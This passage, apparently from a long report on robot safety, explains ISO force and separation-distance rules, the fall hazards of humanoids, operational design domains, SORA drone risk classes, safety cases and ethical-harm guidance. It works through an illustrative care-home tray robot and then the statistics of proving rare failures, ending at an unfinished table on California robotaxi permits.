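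The next step is to look for hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including setup, cleaning and repair. The blade can cut someone, or fly out of the gripper if the power fails. The arm can trap a hand against the bench, or restart while someone is clearing a jam. The tissue job shares the arm's hazards but not the blade's. BSI's text doesn't list every hazard, because the sources of danger are often unique to an application.

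The engineer then estimates how bad each injury could be and how likely it is. Likelihood depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event happens, and whether someone could get out of the way in time. A commonly used chart in ISO 13849, a standard on safety controls, converts these estimates into how reliable the controls must be. If a worker is constantly nearby but can usually move away, the risk of a bruise from a tissue box requires level b, while the risk of a severed tendon requires level d.

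These levels limit how often the control that protects the worker may fail dangerously. Level b allows less than one such failure in 100,000 hours, and level d allows less than one in a million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous running. Prather and Keller report that ISO 10218 typically requires level d for the highest-risk functions of industrial robots.

If the risk is too high, the engineer first tries to remove it by design. The blades could arrive in plastic sleeves, so that the arm never carries a bare edge, or the arm could move more slowly and have a rounded gripper. Guarding comes second, such as a fence that stops the arm when its gate opens, or a light curtain that stops it when someone reaches through. Warning signs, training and gloves come last. The engineer repeats the assessment after each change, because a change can create a new hazard, such as a fence that traps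 a person inside with the robot.

The order reflects how much each measure relies on people behaving well. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes an accident at a Ford factory in Michigan on 25 January 1979, when the inventory system of the parts-picking robots developed a fault. Robert Williams, a worker, climbed into the racks to fetch parts himself, and a robot arm killed him. Two years later Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, went in to check a robot. Opening the gate would have cut the robot's power, but he apparently jumped over the fence, and the robot pushed him into another machine. People bypass fences as well as instructions, so putting a sleeve over the blade is better than relying on either.

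### Letting the robot touch people

An engineer has two main ways to protect people who work near a moving robot arm without a fence. One is power and force limiting, which allows the arm to touch someone but keeps the contact mild. The arm senses resistance through its joints or skin and stops or backs off before the force gets too high.

The acceptable force depends on the part of the body. In 2016 ISO published limits for each part in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and it has since moved most of that document's requirements into ISO 10218. Some of the 2016 force limits are shown below, in newtons. The lower limit applies when a person is caught between the arm and a table, because the force continues. The limit is generally twice as high for a brief bump from which the person is free to recoil.

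| Part of the body | Trapped | Brief bump |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | no allowance |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 |
| Hand | 140 | 280 |
| Thigh | 220 | 440 |

The specification also limits pressure, to about 200 newtons per square centimetre on the back of the hand. The blade in the earlier example exerts five times that pressure when pushed with only 10 newtons, which is far below the force limit. An arm can therefore stay within the force limit and still exceed the pressure limit, depending on the object in its gripper.

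The safe speed also depends on the application. A free hand is light and moves away with the blow, so an arm can usually travel faster near hands than near a chest. A heavier load hits harder, so the arm has to move more slowly when carrying one. Engineers check a finished application by having the robot press or strike a measuring device at the places where contact is likely. Springs and padding in the device imitate the relevant part of the body.

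The pressure limits come mostly from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. Pain normally starts well before injury, so the limits are cautious for a fit adult, but they are a poor guide for a toddler or a ninety-year-old whose skin tears easily. ISO 10218 avoids this problem by covering only workplaces that admit working adults but not the public. A care home that bought a "collaborative" arm on the basis of these limits would be relying on data from people healthier than many of its residents.

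### Keeping the robot away from people

The other method is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows or stops so that it is no longer moving when someone reaches it. BSI lists the annex on calculating the separation distance as a mandatory part of the standard and the annex on contact limits as guidance.

In its simplest form, with constant speeds, the formula in the 2016 specification is:

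S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S is the protective distance, the smallest gap that the system may allow between the person and the robot while it is moving.
- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r the robot's speed towards the person.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the sensor could detect the person until the robot starts to brake.
- T_s is the stopping time, from the start of braking until the robot is still.
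- B is how far the robot travels while braking.
- C is how far a part of the body can get past the edge of the sensing area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position, and Z_r the possible error in the robot's.

In an illustrative case, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. During those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and, if it slows evenly, another 0.15 metres while braking. The gap between them therefore shrinks by 0.89 metres before the robot stops.

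A scanner near the floor detects legs, so C has to allow for an arm stretched out ahead of them, and 0.85 metres is a plausible allowance. If the two position errors add up to 0.1 metres, the protective distance is 1.84 metres. Halving the robot's speed, with the same braking force, also halves the stopping time and reduces the distance to about 1.44 metres. Most of the remaining distance comes from the person's walking speed and reach, which the engineer can't change, but a sensor that detects hands directly could shorten it further.

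At the packing bench, force limiting is suitable for the tissue boxes but not the bare blades, so the worker can stand right beside the arm only when it packs the boxes. With the blades, a protective distance of 1.84 metres would make the arm stop whenever the worker came close enough to tape a carton, so the factory would have to move the worker away or put sleeves on the blades. Protecting the public is harder because a child running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres before the robot stopped, nearly twice as far as the walking adult.

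### When stopping is the hazard

Both methods depend on the robot being safe once it has stopped. A robot arm bolted to a bench can lock its brakes, lose all power and stay where it is. Cutting the power to a legged robot can make it fall, as the emergency stop on AgiBot's X2 does. Locking every joint doesn't make it safe either, according to Prather and Keller, because the robot may be off balance in the locked pose.

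Their survey of current humanoids found an average height of 163 centimetres and an average weight of 66 kilograms. Some weigh close to 90 kilograms, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. If a humanoid of average height toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at nearly 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. This figure is rough because a real robot would bend, but it is about seven times the speed of the arm in the earlier calculation. The protective distance doesn't allow for a fall either. A humanoid could still land on a person who had stopped a metre away from it while it was motionless.

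Falling is also hard to assess with the usual measure of safety, the expected number of dangerous failures per hour. Engineers can estimate that number for a relay or a brake, but a humanoid can slip on a wet tile even when every component is working. Prather and Keller therefore think a success rate in given conditions would describe balance better. They point to self-driving cars, where engineers already analyse harm that occurs without any fault. They add that no standard test yet exists for a robot's ability to recover its balance.

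Safety standards for machines also commonly require that stopping not create new hazards. A walking humanoid could fall if a rule required it to freeze at once. It may need to take another step or throw out an arm to stop without falling, but if a rule let it move freely, it could hit the person it was stopping for.

Makers have several answers. Neura Robotics told Mint that its two-legged robot, which weighs about 80 kilograms, first tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a demolished building. That would reduce the area at risk, but a small child could still be underneath, and the only evidence so far is the company's own claim. Agility's humanoids work inside a transparent plastic cage at a car-parts factory, which is the usual way to protect people but prevents them from working beside the robots.

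Dexmate, another maker, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base. Its co-founder says the robot will not fall. A wheeled robot can still tip if a long arm carries a heavy load, but engineers know how to test for that. On a flat factory floor, wheels remove most of the hazard by design, and people assessing risk should prefer that to a cage or a warning. Legs are easier to justify where there are stairs or rubble.

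Brad Porter, who runs a company that makes wheeled robots with arms, thinks people should keep the risks of humanoids in perspective. Makers told Mint they knew of no humanoid that had seriously injured or killed anyone. That is mildly reassuring at best, because relatively few humanoids have worked close to people for long, and some in factories work behind barriers.

### The standards for humanoids and service robots

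ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that can fall over when they lose power. The standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers self-balancing robots with any number of legs, wheels and arms, provided they work in places closed to the public. The committee chose this definition partly because nobody could agree on what a humanoid is. Carole Franklin, head of standards development at the American trade association A3, explains in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that robots vary too much in their arms, legs and wheels to be defined by shape.

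According to its proposal on a BSI page, the standard was meant to fill a gap left by three others. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not apply in factories. An American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08-1, doesn't exclude legged machines, but Prather and Keller note that it covers only instability caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

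ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By mid-2026 the text had reached stage 30.20, when committee members begin reviewing a first full draft. A draft for public comment and a vote by national standards bodies normally follow. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, which she considers quick for a standard. China wants to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), so many humanoids will be at work before the standard is finished.

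ISO 25785-1 will also cover only the robot. A separate part on applications is due later, so for some time engineers may have rules for a self-balancing robot but none written specifically for the job it does. The first part excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A factory's humanoid would therefore not be covered if it were steered entirely by remote control, although it would hit the ground just as hard if it fell.

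The dancing robot at Haidilao would be outside it too, because a restaurant is open to the public. Robots in such places come under ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots. The revised edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends to commercial as well as personal uses and covers physical contact between people and robots. ISO registered the final draft for approval (stage 50.00) in July 2025 and still listed it at that stage in mid-2026.

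The 2014 edition requires makers to minimise the risk that a robot will overturn or fall, and refers them to wheelchair standards for test methods. Prather and Keller object that this doesn't address robots that balance themselves, since a wheelchair doesn't need to step to stay upright. Waiting for ISO 25785-1 won't solve the problem for a restaurant or care home that wants a walking humanoid.

### What the standards leave out

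All of these documents are mainly about injury. An engineer starts a risk assessment by writing down the intended use, and assumes that somebody wants a robot for it. Suppose a care home wants a robot to wash its residents. The engineer might show that the arms never press too hard, the water is never too hot and the base can't tip over. The assessment would still have no place to record that a resident wanted a nurse to do it.

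ISO 12100 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, so distress could count if it made a resident ill. Prather and Keller call for new guidance on emotional dependence, which they list among the main risks of humanoids that support elderly people, and on excessive trust, which they list among the main risks of robot receptionists. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety.

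Guidance of this kind would mostly address performance objections, since a better robot might cause neither dependence nor misplaced trust, but it would not address the Sparrows' objection to imitation affection. A safety standard can arguably leave that question out, because the experts on an ISO committee know how hard an arm can press on a hand but have no special authority to decide whether a machine should wash an old man. The problem arises when a deployer assumes that a robot certified as safe for a task should also be doing it.

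China may try to bring the two closer together. A draft plan from its industry ministry, open for comment until late September 2026, proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028. Xinhua reports that they would cover ethical requirements and social impact assessments as well as capability tests and safety. A social impact assessment could at least record what the care home's residents wanted, but it would protect them only if a bad result could stop the home from using the robot.

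## How can a deployer decide where a robot may work?

The deployer chooses what a robot will be used for before an engineer assesses its safety, and should begin that choice with the job instead of the robot. If a care home's lunches arrive cold, a heated trolley might solve the problem cheaply, and so might another kitchen assistant or a change in serving times. If a robot still looks better than any of these, the deployer can ask what kind of robot the job needs and whether it has to be shaped like a person.

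### Does the robot need a human shape?

*Responsible Humanoids* (Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues, 2026) questions three arguments for building humanoids. The first is that a human form is the most efficient one for taking over unpleasant or short-staffed jobs in workplaces built for people. The second is that a humanoid is a general-purpose machine that can do everything a person can. The third is that humanoids are "physical AI", which will open the next stage of a global AI race that has so far been about text and images.

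The race gives a care home no reason to buy a humanoid, though it may lead a government or an investor to pay for humanoids. Generality is more attractive to a buyer, because one machine could both carry trays and fold sheets. But each job would need its own assessment, so the buyer saves only on hardware. Lemaignan and colleagues add that most humanoid software is still at the prototype stage, and that developers often reuse the same code in factories, schools and homes for the elderly without systematically adapting or testing it.

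The case for the human form is strongest where a workplace was built around the human body and would be expensive to rebuild, as with electrical switch panels. According to *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a humanoid could in theory operate a panel from the worker's usual position, with the existing handles and tools and less rebuilding. In the study, an operator used virtual reality to steer a Unitree G1 humanoid while a software filter kept its arm away from neighbouring switches. Operators reported success in 10 of 12 attempts, and the robot never moved a wrong switch, but twelve attempts are too few to show that it is safe. The human form also causes part of the difficulty, because a robot that walks up to a panel stops in a slightly different place each time, so engineers can't calibrate its arm just once.

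A human appearance can also be useful in itself. Lemaignan and colleagues accept that robots for autistic children benefit from it. Elsewhere it may do harm. People tend to trust a humanlike robot before it has proved reliable, so they may stand too close or be slow to intervene when it malfunctions. Some older people who live alone find certain robot companions infantilising. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) warns that humanoids in public places attract vandals, as self-driving cars have. Masselin, who runs the humanoid company Wandercraft, writes in *How Human Should a Humanoid Be?* that imitating people is often a distraction.

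*Responsible Humanoids*, a position paper with no new experiments, says that humanoids have few uses. That claim is quickly becoming outdated, since humanoids now load bearings and sort car parts. But most of those jobs are on flat factory floors, where wheels would probably work as well and use less power. A deployer can decide whether its own building needs a humanoid by listing the tasks there that a wheeled or fixed machine couldn't do, such as climbing a ladder. If there are none, the human shape adds risks of falling and misplaced trust, with little benefit to the deployer.

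### Writing down the permitted conditions

After choosing a task and a type of machine, the deployer has to decide where and when the robot may work. Engineers of self-driving cars record such decisions in an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions under which an automated system is designed to work.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) starts from all the conditions a vehicle could meet, including terrain, roads, weather and traffic. The operational design domain is the subset of those conditions in which engineers have designed the vehicle to operate safely. Engineers specify the domain with statements about attributes, such as "rain: light or none". The vehicle should operate only while the conditions around it are within the domain.

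The standard for writing these specifications, ISO's *Road Vehicles*, applies mainly to cars that can drive themselves in some conditions but not all. A car that could drive itself anywhere would have an unlimited domain. A company that sells a humanoid as able to do almost anything is implying that its domain is nearly unlimited, and a buyer should ask for a list of the conditions in which the robot can work. BSI (2025) gives practical guidance on writing such a list.

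*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a scheme that sorts road conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic objects, meaning things that move. The headings work indoors with little change. An illustrative entry for a robot that carries trays in a care home, with two extra rows, might look like this:

| Heading | Permitted conditions |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Corridor from kitchen to dining room; level, dry floor; at least 1.5 metres of clear width |
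| Environment | Ceiling lights on; fire alarm silent |
| Dynamic objects | Up to four people in the corridor, with or without walkers or wheelchairs; nobody on the floor |
| Hours | Monday to Friday, 12.00 to 13.30, with a trained carer in the dining room |
| Robot | At most 0.5 metres per second; covered trays; no hot liquids |

The numbers are there because "not too crowded" would mean different things to the cook and a carer. The hours have little to do with what the robot can physically do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can get through a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed there at certain hours under hospital policy. An operational design domain can therefore record what people have permitted as well as what the robot can do.

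According to the agricultural paper, the manufacturer defines the domain and the operator is responsible for keeping the system inside it. A deployer can safely narrow the domain, for example by closing a corridor during visiting hours. It shouldn't widen the domain without new tests, because the manufacturer has no evidence about what happens outside it.

### Matching the demands to the place

A deployer needs to know how much care to take in each place, which a list of permitted conditions doesn't show. Drone regulators have worked this out in unusual detail. *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, gives drone operators a ten-step method for assessing a proposed flight.

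The operator first rates the risk to people on the ground, using the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people per square kilometre below. It then rates the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft, from a to d. A table combines the two ratings into an assurance level from I to VI, which represents the confidence needed that the flight will stay under control. The level determines how robustly the operator should meet each of 17 safety objectives.

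Take a drone one metre across with a top speed of 25 metres per second, flying where crewed aircraft are rare (air risk a or b). The operator has not yet claimed credit for any safety measures.

| | Small farms | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | Under 50 | Under 5,000 |
| Ground risk class | 3 | 5 |
| Assurance level | II | IV |
| Competence of the operator | Low | High |
| Operating procedures | Medium | High |
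| Automatic protection against human error | Not required | Medium |
| Design for adverse weather and surroundings | Not required | High |

Each tenfold increase in population density adds one to the ground risk class, so a hundredfold increase adds two. All 17 objectives are stricter over the suburb, including six that the rural operator does not normally have to demonstrate. Operators can usually meet a low requirement by declaring that they comply, but for stricter ones they must provide evidence that an outside body may review.

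The operator can lower the class by reducing the danger. Each point of credit represents roughly a 90 per cent reduction in risk. The operator could get one point for a sufficiently reliable parachute and another for showing that buildings would shelter people from the falling drone. Together, the two points would bring the suburban flight back to class 3 and level II.

SORA also covers the land outside the permitted area, in case the drone escapes. If a crowd of between 40,000 and 400,000 gathers within a kilometre, the drone at level II needs medium containment, while the drone at level IV needs only low. The level II drone needs more because its rural operator has given less evidence that it can keep the drone under control, and because the contrast between its flight area and the crowd next to it is greater.

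SORA's numbers don't carry over to a care home, where people per square kilometre doesn't usefully describe a corridor used by the same dozen frail people every day. Its ground risk table also treats a hundred hospice patients the same as a hundred runners, and doesn't account for whether they want a drone overhead. But a deployer can follow the same order of work, describing the place and the people first and using that description to decide what must be shown about the robot. A deployer can also consider, as SORA does, what the robot could reach if it left its permitted area. A robot with a short record shouldn't work next to an open stairwell, even if the stairwell is outside that area.

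### Making the safety case

SORA's last step asks the operator to put everything together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the tray robot, one claim might be that it won't knock down a resident in the corridor at lunchtime. The argument for that claim might be that the robot's scanner detects anyone in its path, including someone bent over a walker, and that the robot always stops before reaching them. The evidence might be maintenance records for the brakes and stopping tests in that corridor with the models of walker the residents use.

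People are most likely to leave out the argument, because a thick folder of test reports looks convincing without one. Suppose the maker supplies a certificate that any bump from the robot stays within the published force limits. Those limits concern pain, and a push that doesn't hurt could still knock over a 90-year-old woman. Writing out the argument would show that the certificate is good evidence that the robot won't bruise a fit adult, but isn't enough to support the home's claim, which was about falls.

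The evidence should also cover what happens when something breaks. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing before release whether a robot completes its tasks and whether its monitors, limits, brakes and backup controls work together during a fault. In the care home, somebody should test this before residents are in the corridor, by covering the scanner or cutting the power while the robot is carrying a full tray.

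### Harms that leave no bruise

A safety case usually deals with injury. For other kinds of harm, a deployer can use BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design and use of robots, first published in 2016. The current edition (BSI, 2023) is meant for managers and operators as well as designers, so it is also meant for care home managers.

*Pflegeroboter*, a 2018 book on care robots, quotes the 2016 edition's definition of ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". Examples include embarrassment, humiliation and being disregarded. The guide's list of hazards that could cause such harm includes deception, dehumanisation and "unsuitable divergent use", which roughly means using a robot for another purpose that doesn't suit it. A resident served by a tray robot might believe that it is fond of her, or feel that the home is treating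 her like an object. A carer might also send the robot to fetch a resident, though it is meant for carrying trays.

The guide's table lists the risk from each hazard, a way to reduce it and a way to check that the reduction worked. Stahl writes in *Pflegeroboter* that the assessor should review the hazards with the people who may be affected, and consider unauthorised use and foreseeable misuse. As a rule of thumb, the robot should pose no greater ethical risk than a person doing the same thing. This rule is easy enough to apply when a robot carries a tray, but much harder when it keeps someone company, because people disagree about what a human visitor gives that a robot doesn't.

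*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) points out that BS 8611 is guidance and that nobody can claim to comply with it. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025), in *X-HAZOP*, add that such standards list hazards without giving a process for finding them. They adapted a process from chemical-plant safety reviews, in which a group applies set words such as "late", "more" and "never" to each of the robot's functions and asks what would happen. In a home where some residents can't remember whether they have eaten, for example, it is worth asking what would happen if lunch never arrived.

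Menon and colleagues tried the method with five university researchers and with 13 school students aged 13 to 17. Participants considered a robot that reminds people to take their medicine. They noticed that a user might start to trust it with wider medical matters, or believe it was monitoring them when it wasn't. No care home residents took part. The trial also had no comparison group, so it is hard to know whether participants would have identified as many problems in an ordinary conversation. The results do suggest that people with no engineering training can contribute.

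### An illustrative case of a care home and its lunches

Suppose a care home has 40 residents, of whom 25 eat in the dining room, and its manager is considering a robot to carry their meals.

The manager first writes down the purpose. Three carers each spend 20 minutes at lunch fetching trays, and she wants that hour to go to residents who need help with eating. She then compares alternatives. A heated trolley keeps food warm, but a carer still has to push it. A kitchen assistant would be better than any robot, but two advertisements have brought no applicants. A simple robot with shelves could make the trips, but the cook has no time to load it. That leaves a robot with two arms, which can lift trays off the kitchen counter, and it can have wheels because it doesn't need legs anywhere on the route.

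Next she considers who will be there. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes corridors full of walkers, wheelchairs, hoists and oxygen stands, and classes such homes as extreme environments for robots. In this home, half the residents use walkers, several have dementia, and grandchildren visit at weekends. A therapist quoted in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) thought it important that residents could lean on a robot that walked with them. Residents may well lean on a robot that carries trays too, even if its maker didn't intend it, so it must not tip or roll away.

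The worst plausible harm is probably a fall, since a broken hip can end an old person's independence or life. A wrong tray could be just as serious, because a resident who has trouble swallowing may choke on ordinary food. The manager therefore decides that the robot must give way to everyone, and that a carer must take each tray from it and check the name before serving. The manager also keeps soup and tea on the trolley.

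The robot may work in the corridor and at the edge of the dining room, during the hours in the table above. It may not work on weekends, because of the children, or in bedrooms, partly because it has cameras. The Sparrows' worry about the cleaner also applies in bedrooms, since the carer who brings the tray may be the only person a bedridden resident talks to before evening.

If any condition fails, for instance because someone is sitting on the floor, the robot stops, keeps the tray level and calls a carer. *Physical AI* advises choosing a safe state that suits the machine's mechanics, and a wheeled robot can safely stand still. A stopped robot may still endanger other people, though, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that evacuation rules limit where a large robot can wait or turn. The home therefore marks two parking bays and requires brakes that a carer can release by hand to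 push the robot out of the way during a fire.

Anyone, including residents and visitors, can stop the robot by pressing a large button on its front or back. The three-button combination on AgiBot's X2 would be unsuitable here. Only a trained carer can restart the robot, so staff use the trolley instead when no trained carer is on shift.

The manager also lists the uses she refuses. The robot will not carry medicines, feed anyone, enter bedrooms, record what residents do, or lift or steady people. She writes this down in advance because it will be tempting to make exceptions when two carers are off sick and the robot is idle.

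Finally, she decides what would end the deployment. She will stop it if the robot knocks anyone over, if two wrong trays get past the name check in a month, or if carers have to rescue the robot more than once per lunch on average. She will also stop it if the residents' committee asks her to, or if the rota shows after three months that the hour saved is not going to residents. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend tracking staff workload and recovery time after faults, among other measures, and the lifting robot in James Wright's nursing home failed on those two. A trial is reasonable on these terms, starting with covered trays in an empty corridor.

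### The same robot and a resident who wants to stand up

A month later, a carer asks whether the robot could help a resident out of her armchair. The answer should be no, even though the robot is probably strong enough and has a clean record with the trays.

The safety case for delivering meals depended on the robot never touching anyone. That argument no longer applies now that the robot has to hold the resident and take part of her weight, and a month of delivering lunches without incident is no evidence that it can do this safely. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues classify delivery robots as service robots, which have little contact with patients and pose minimal risk, and robots that help people move as assistive robots.

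Stopping is no longer safe either. If the robot freezes halfway, the resident is left hanging between sitting and standing, and if its arms go limp, she falls. The permitted conditions have to cover the resident as well as the room, including her weight, her weaker side and whether she gets dizzy when she stands. Some of this changes within a morning, and a camera may not show it.

If a carer stood beside her in case something went wrong, the robot would save nothing, because the carer could help her up instead, with a standing hoist if necessary. The alternatives are also much better than they were for the meals, since a riser chair or a grab rail would let her stand when she likes, under her own control.

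Most of this is an objection to how well the robot performs, and a robot designed for the job might perform well enough. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) describe how they approached safety for a robot that works in close contact with patients during breast scans. They mapped the procedure with clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives, and searched it for hazards using two established methods. They then wrote safety requirements that depend less on somebody reacting correctly at the right moment. They did this early in development, whereas the care home would be adding the task to a robot designed to carry trays.

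### Two objections to the procedure

A manager who already wants a robot can follow every step above and still reach the answer she wanted, by describing the purpose so that only a robot fits it and dismissing the trolley in a line. Lemaignan and colleagues say that responsible robotics needs continuous reflection instead of a "one-time ethical checklist", and they worry that calls for trustworthy systems may become a marketing exercise. The tools allow this, since self-declaration is enough for SORA's low requirements and there is no compliance with BS 8611 to check.

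The best protection is to make the difficult decisions early. JARUS's method pauses after the ninth step so that an operator and a regulator can reach a preliminary agreement on the requirements before the operator compiles its full evidence. Before any supplier brings in a robot, a care home can likewise write down what the robot is for, what the home will refuse and the conditions for stopping, and give copies to residents and their families. If the home promised an hour of help with eating and then cut a carer from the lunch shift, residents and families can point to the written promise. Counting refusals also helps, because a deployer that has never turned down a robot is probably not really assessing them.

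These measures make self-deception harder but don't prevent it. A robotaxi company may need to convince a regulator before it gets a permit, but a care home may only have to convince itself. The objection is largely right where no outsider reads the documents.

The other objection is that no list covers everything. *Setting AI in context* (2022) points out that the usual definition of an operational design domain helps little in arguing that a specification is complete, and that nobody can guarantee any level of safety outside the domain. In a care home, for example, a visitor may bring a dog, a resident may faint and fall against the robot, or somebody may hang Christmas decorations over its scanner.

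Part of the answer is to list the conditions the deployer permits, rather than those it forbids. A dog that isn't on the list is then outside the domain, and the robot stops even if nobody had thought of dogs. But this works only if somebody notices that a condition isn't met. The robot may mistake the dog for a low trolley, and it can't know that a resident has started taking a drug that makes her unsteady. Carers have to catch such things, so the conditions must be few and simple enough for a busy person to check at a glance. JARUS similarly says operators should have a way to learn about local changes, such as special events, that would undermine their assumptions. The deployer should revise the safety case after each surprise, as *Physical AI* also recommends.

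Narrowing the conditions in which a robot may work reduces surprises but also makes the robot less useful. A tray robot that stopped whenever it saw a walking frame would rarely deliver lunch in a home where half the residents use one. A deployer can accept more surprises when each is likely to do little harm. Most surprises for a robot carrying covered trays at half a metre per second will only make lunch cold, but a single surprise while a robot is helping a resident out of her chair could break her hip.

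## How much evidence should come before permission?

The manager of the care home has to decide how many successful trips the robot must make in an empty corridor before she lets it in among the residents. A supplier's demonstration is little help. The supplier chooses the corridor, the tray and the lighting, and can film a successful delivery even if the robot drops nine trays in ten.

### What a hundred faultless trips show

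Suppose the robot makes 100 trips in the home's own corridor without dropping anything. To see how often it might still fail, let p be the chance that it fails on any one trip. The chance that a trip goes well is then 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trips all go well is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that reasonably fits the record is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

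(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n trials without a failure, 3/n is therefore a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For 100 trips the bound is about 3 per cent. If the robot carries 25 trays out and brings 25 back each day, a 3 per cent failure rate would mean 1.5 failures among the 50 objects it handles daily. The true rate may well be much lower, but 100 trips aren't enough to show this. For a single successful demonstration, the exact equation gives an upper bound of 95 per cent.

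The calculation also assumes that nobody has picked out the good results. If 20 suppliers each have a robot that fails on 3 per cent of trips, about one of them will complete 100 trips without a failure, and that supplier will show the manager the result. A supplier who restarts the count after every failure will also reach 100 eventually. The manager should therefore set the number of trips in advance and count all of them. If one trip in the 100 fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 per cent.

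Surgeons faced the same problem when keyhole surgery was new. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) looked at published series of appendix and gall bladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. These results were still compatible with a true rate as high as 4 in 1,000 operations for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call an operation the method of choice based on one such study.

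The manager can also use the rule to work out how long to test. To show that something happens no more than once in a given period, she needs about three such periods without it. Three weeks without a dropped tray are enough if she can accept one a week. But if she can accept only one resident knocked over in ten years, she needs thirty years without an accident, which is longer than the robot will last.

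Some statisticians find the rule too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the new trials with all existing knowledge, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". If the same model had carried trays in 200 similar homes, the manager would be foolish to ignore that record, though a new humanoid may not have one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. If engineers test five parts of the robot 100 times each without a failure, adding the five 3 per cent bounds gives 15 per cent, which is higher than the evidence warrants. Engineers can avoid this problem by testing whole trips.

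### Rare harm and 275 million miles

Road deaths are so rare that self-driving cars would have to cover a very long distance to show that they are safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that distance in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Under the rule of three, dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

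That assumes that nobody dies. If the cars do kill people, but 20 per cent less often than human drivers, it takes far more driving to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

| Outcome | Miles without a single case, to show a rate no worse than human drivers' | Miles to show a rate 20 per cent better, if some cases occur |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
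| Reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The calculation treats every mile as an independent trial with the same risk. The roads, weather and traffic in the tests therefore have to match those in use, so miles on dry, wide streets in Phoenix are poor evidence about fog in San Francisco. The software also has to stay the same, but companies update it constantly. Independence is doubtful too, because cars running the same software can make the same mistake. The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) mentions two of Waymo's robotaxis that crashed into the same truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other.

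The benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treat the death rate from human driving as known and fixed, but note that it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. The rate also averages over motorcycles, lorries and every kind of road.

Ten years later, the mileage is less of an obstacle. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). Driving nonstop, a fleet of that size could cover 275 million miles in about four months. But a fleet that large exists only because regulators have already let it carry paying passengers. All the companies testing in California drove a combined total of a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 30 years.

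The best evidence about rare harm therefore comes after permission, which is a problem for anyone who wants proof first. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and regulations that officials plan from the start to revise as they learn more. California's robotaxi permits work roughly this way.

### California's permits, stage by stage

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive themselves on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry the public. The DMV rewrote its rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three stages, with these requirements for an ordinary car:

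| Stage | What the company may do | Main evidence needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
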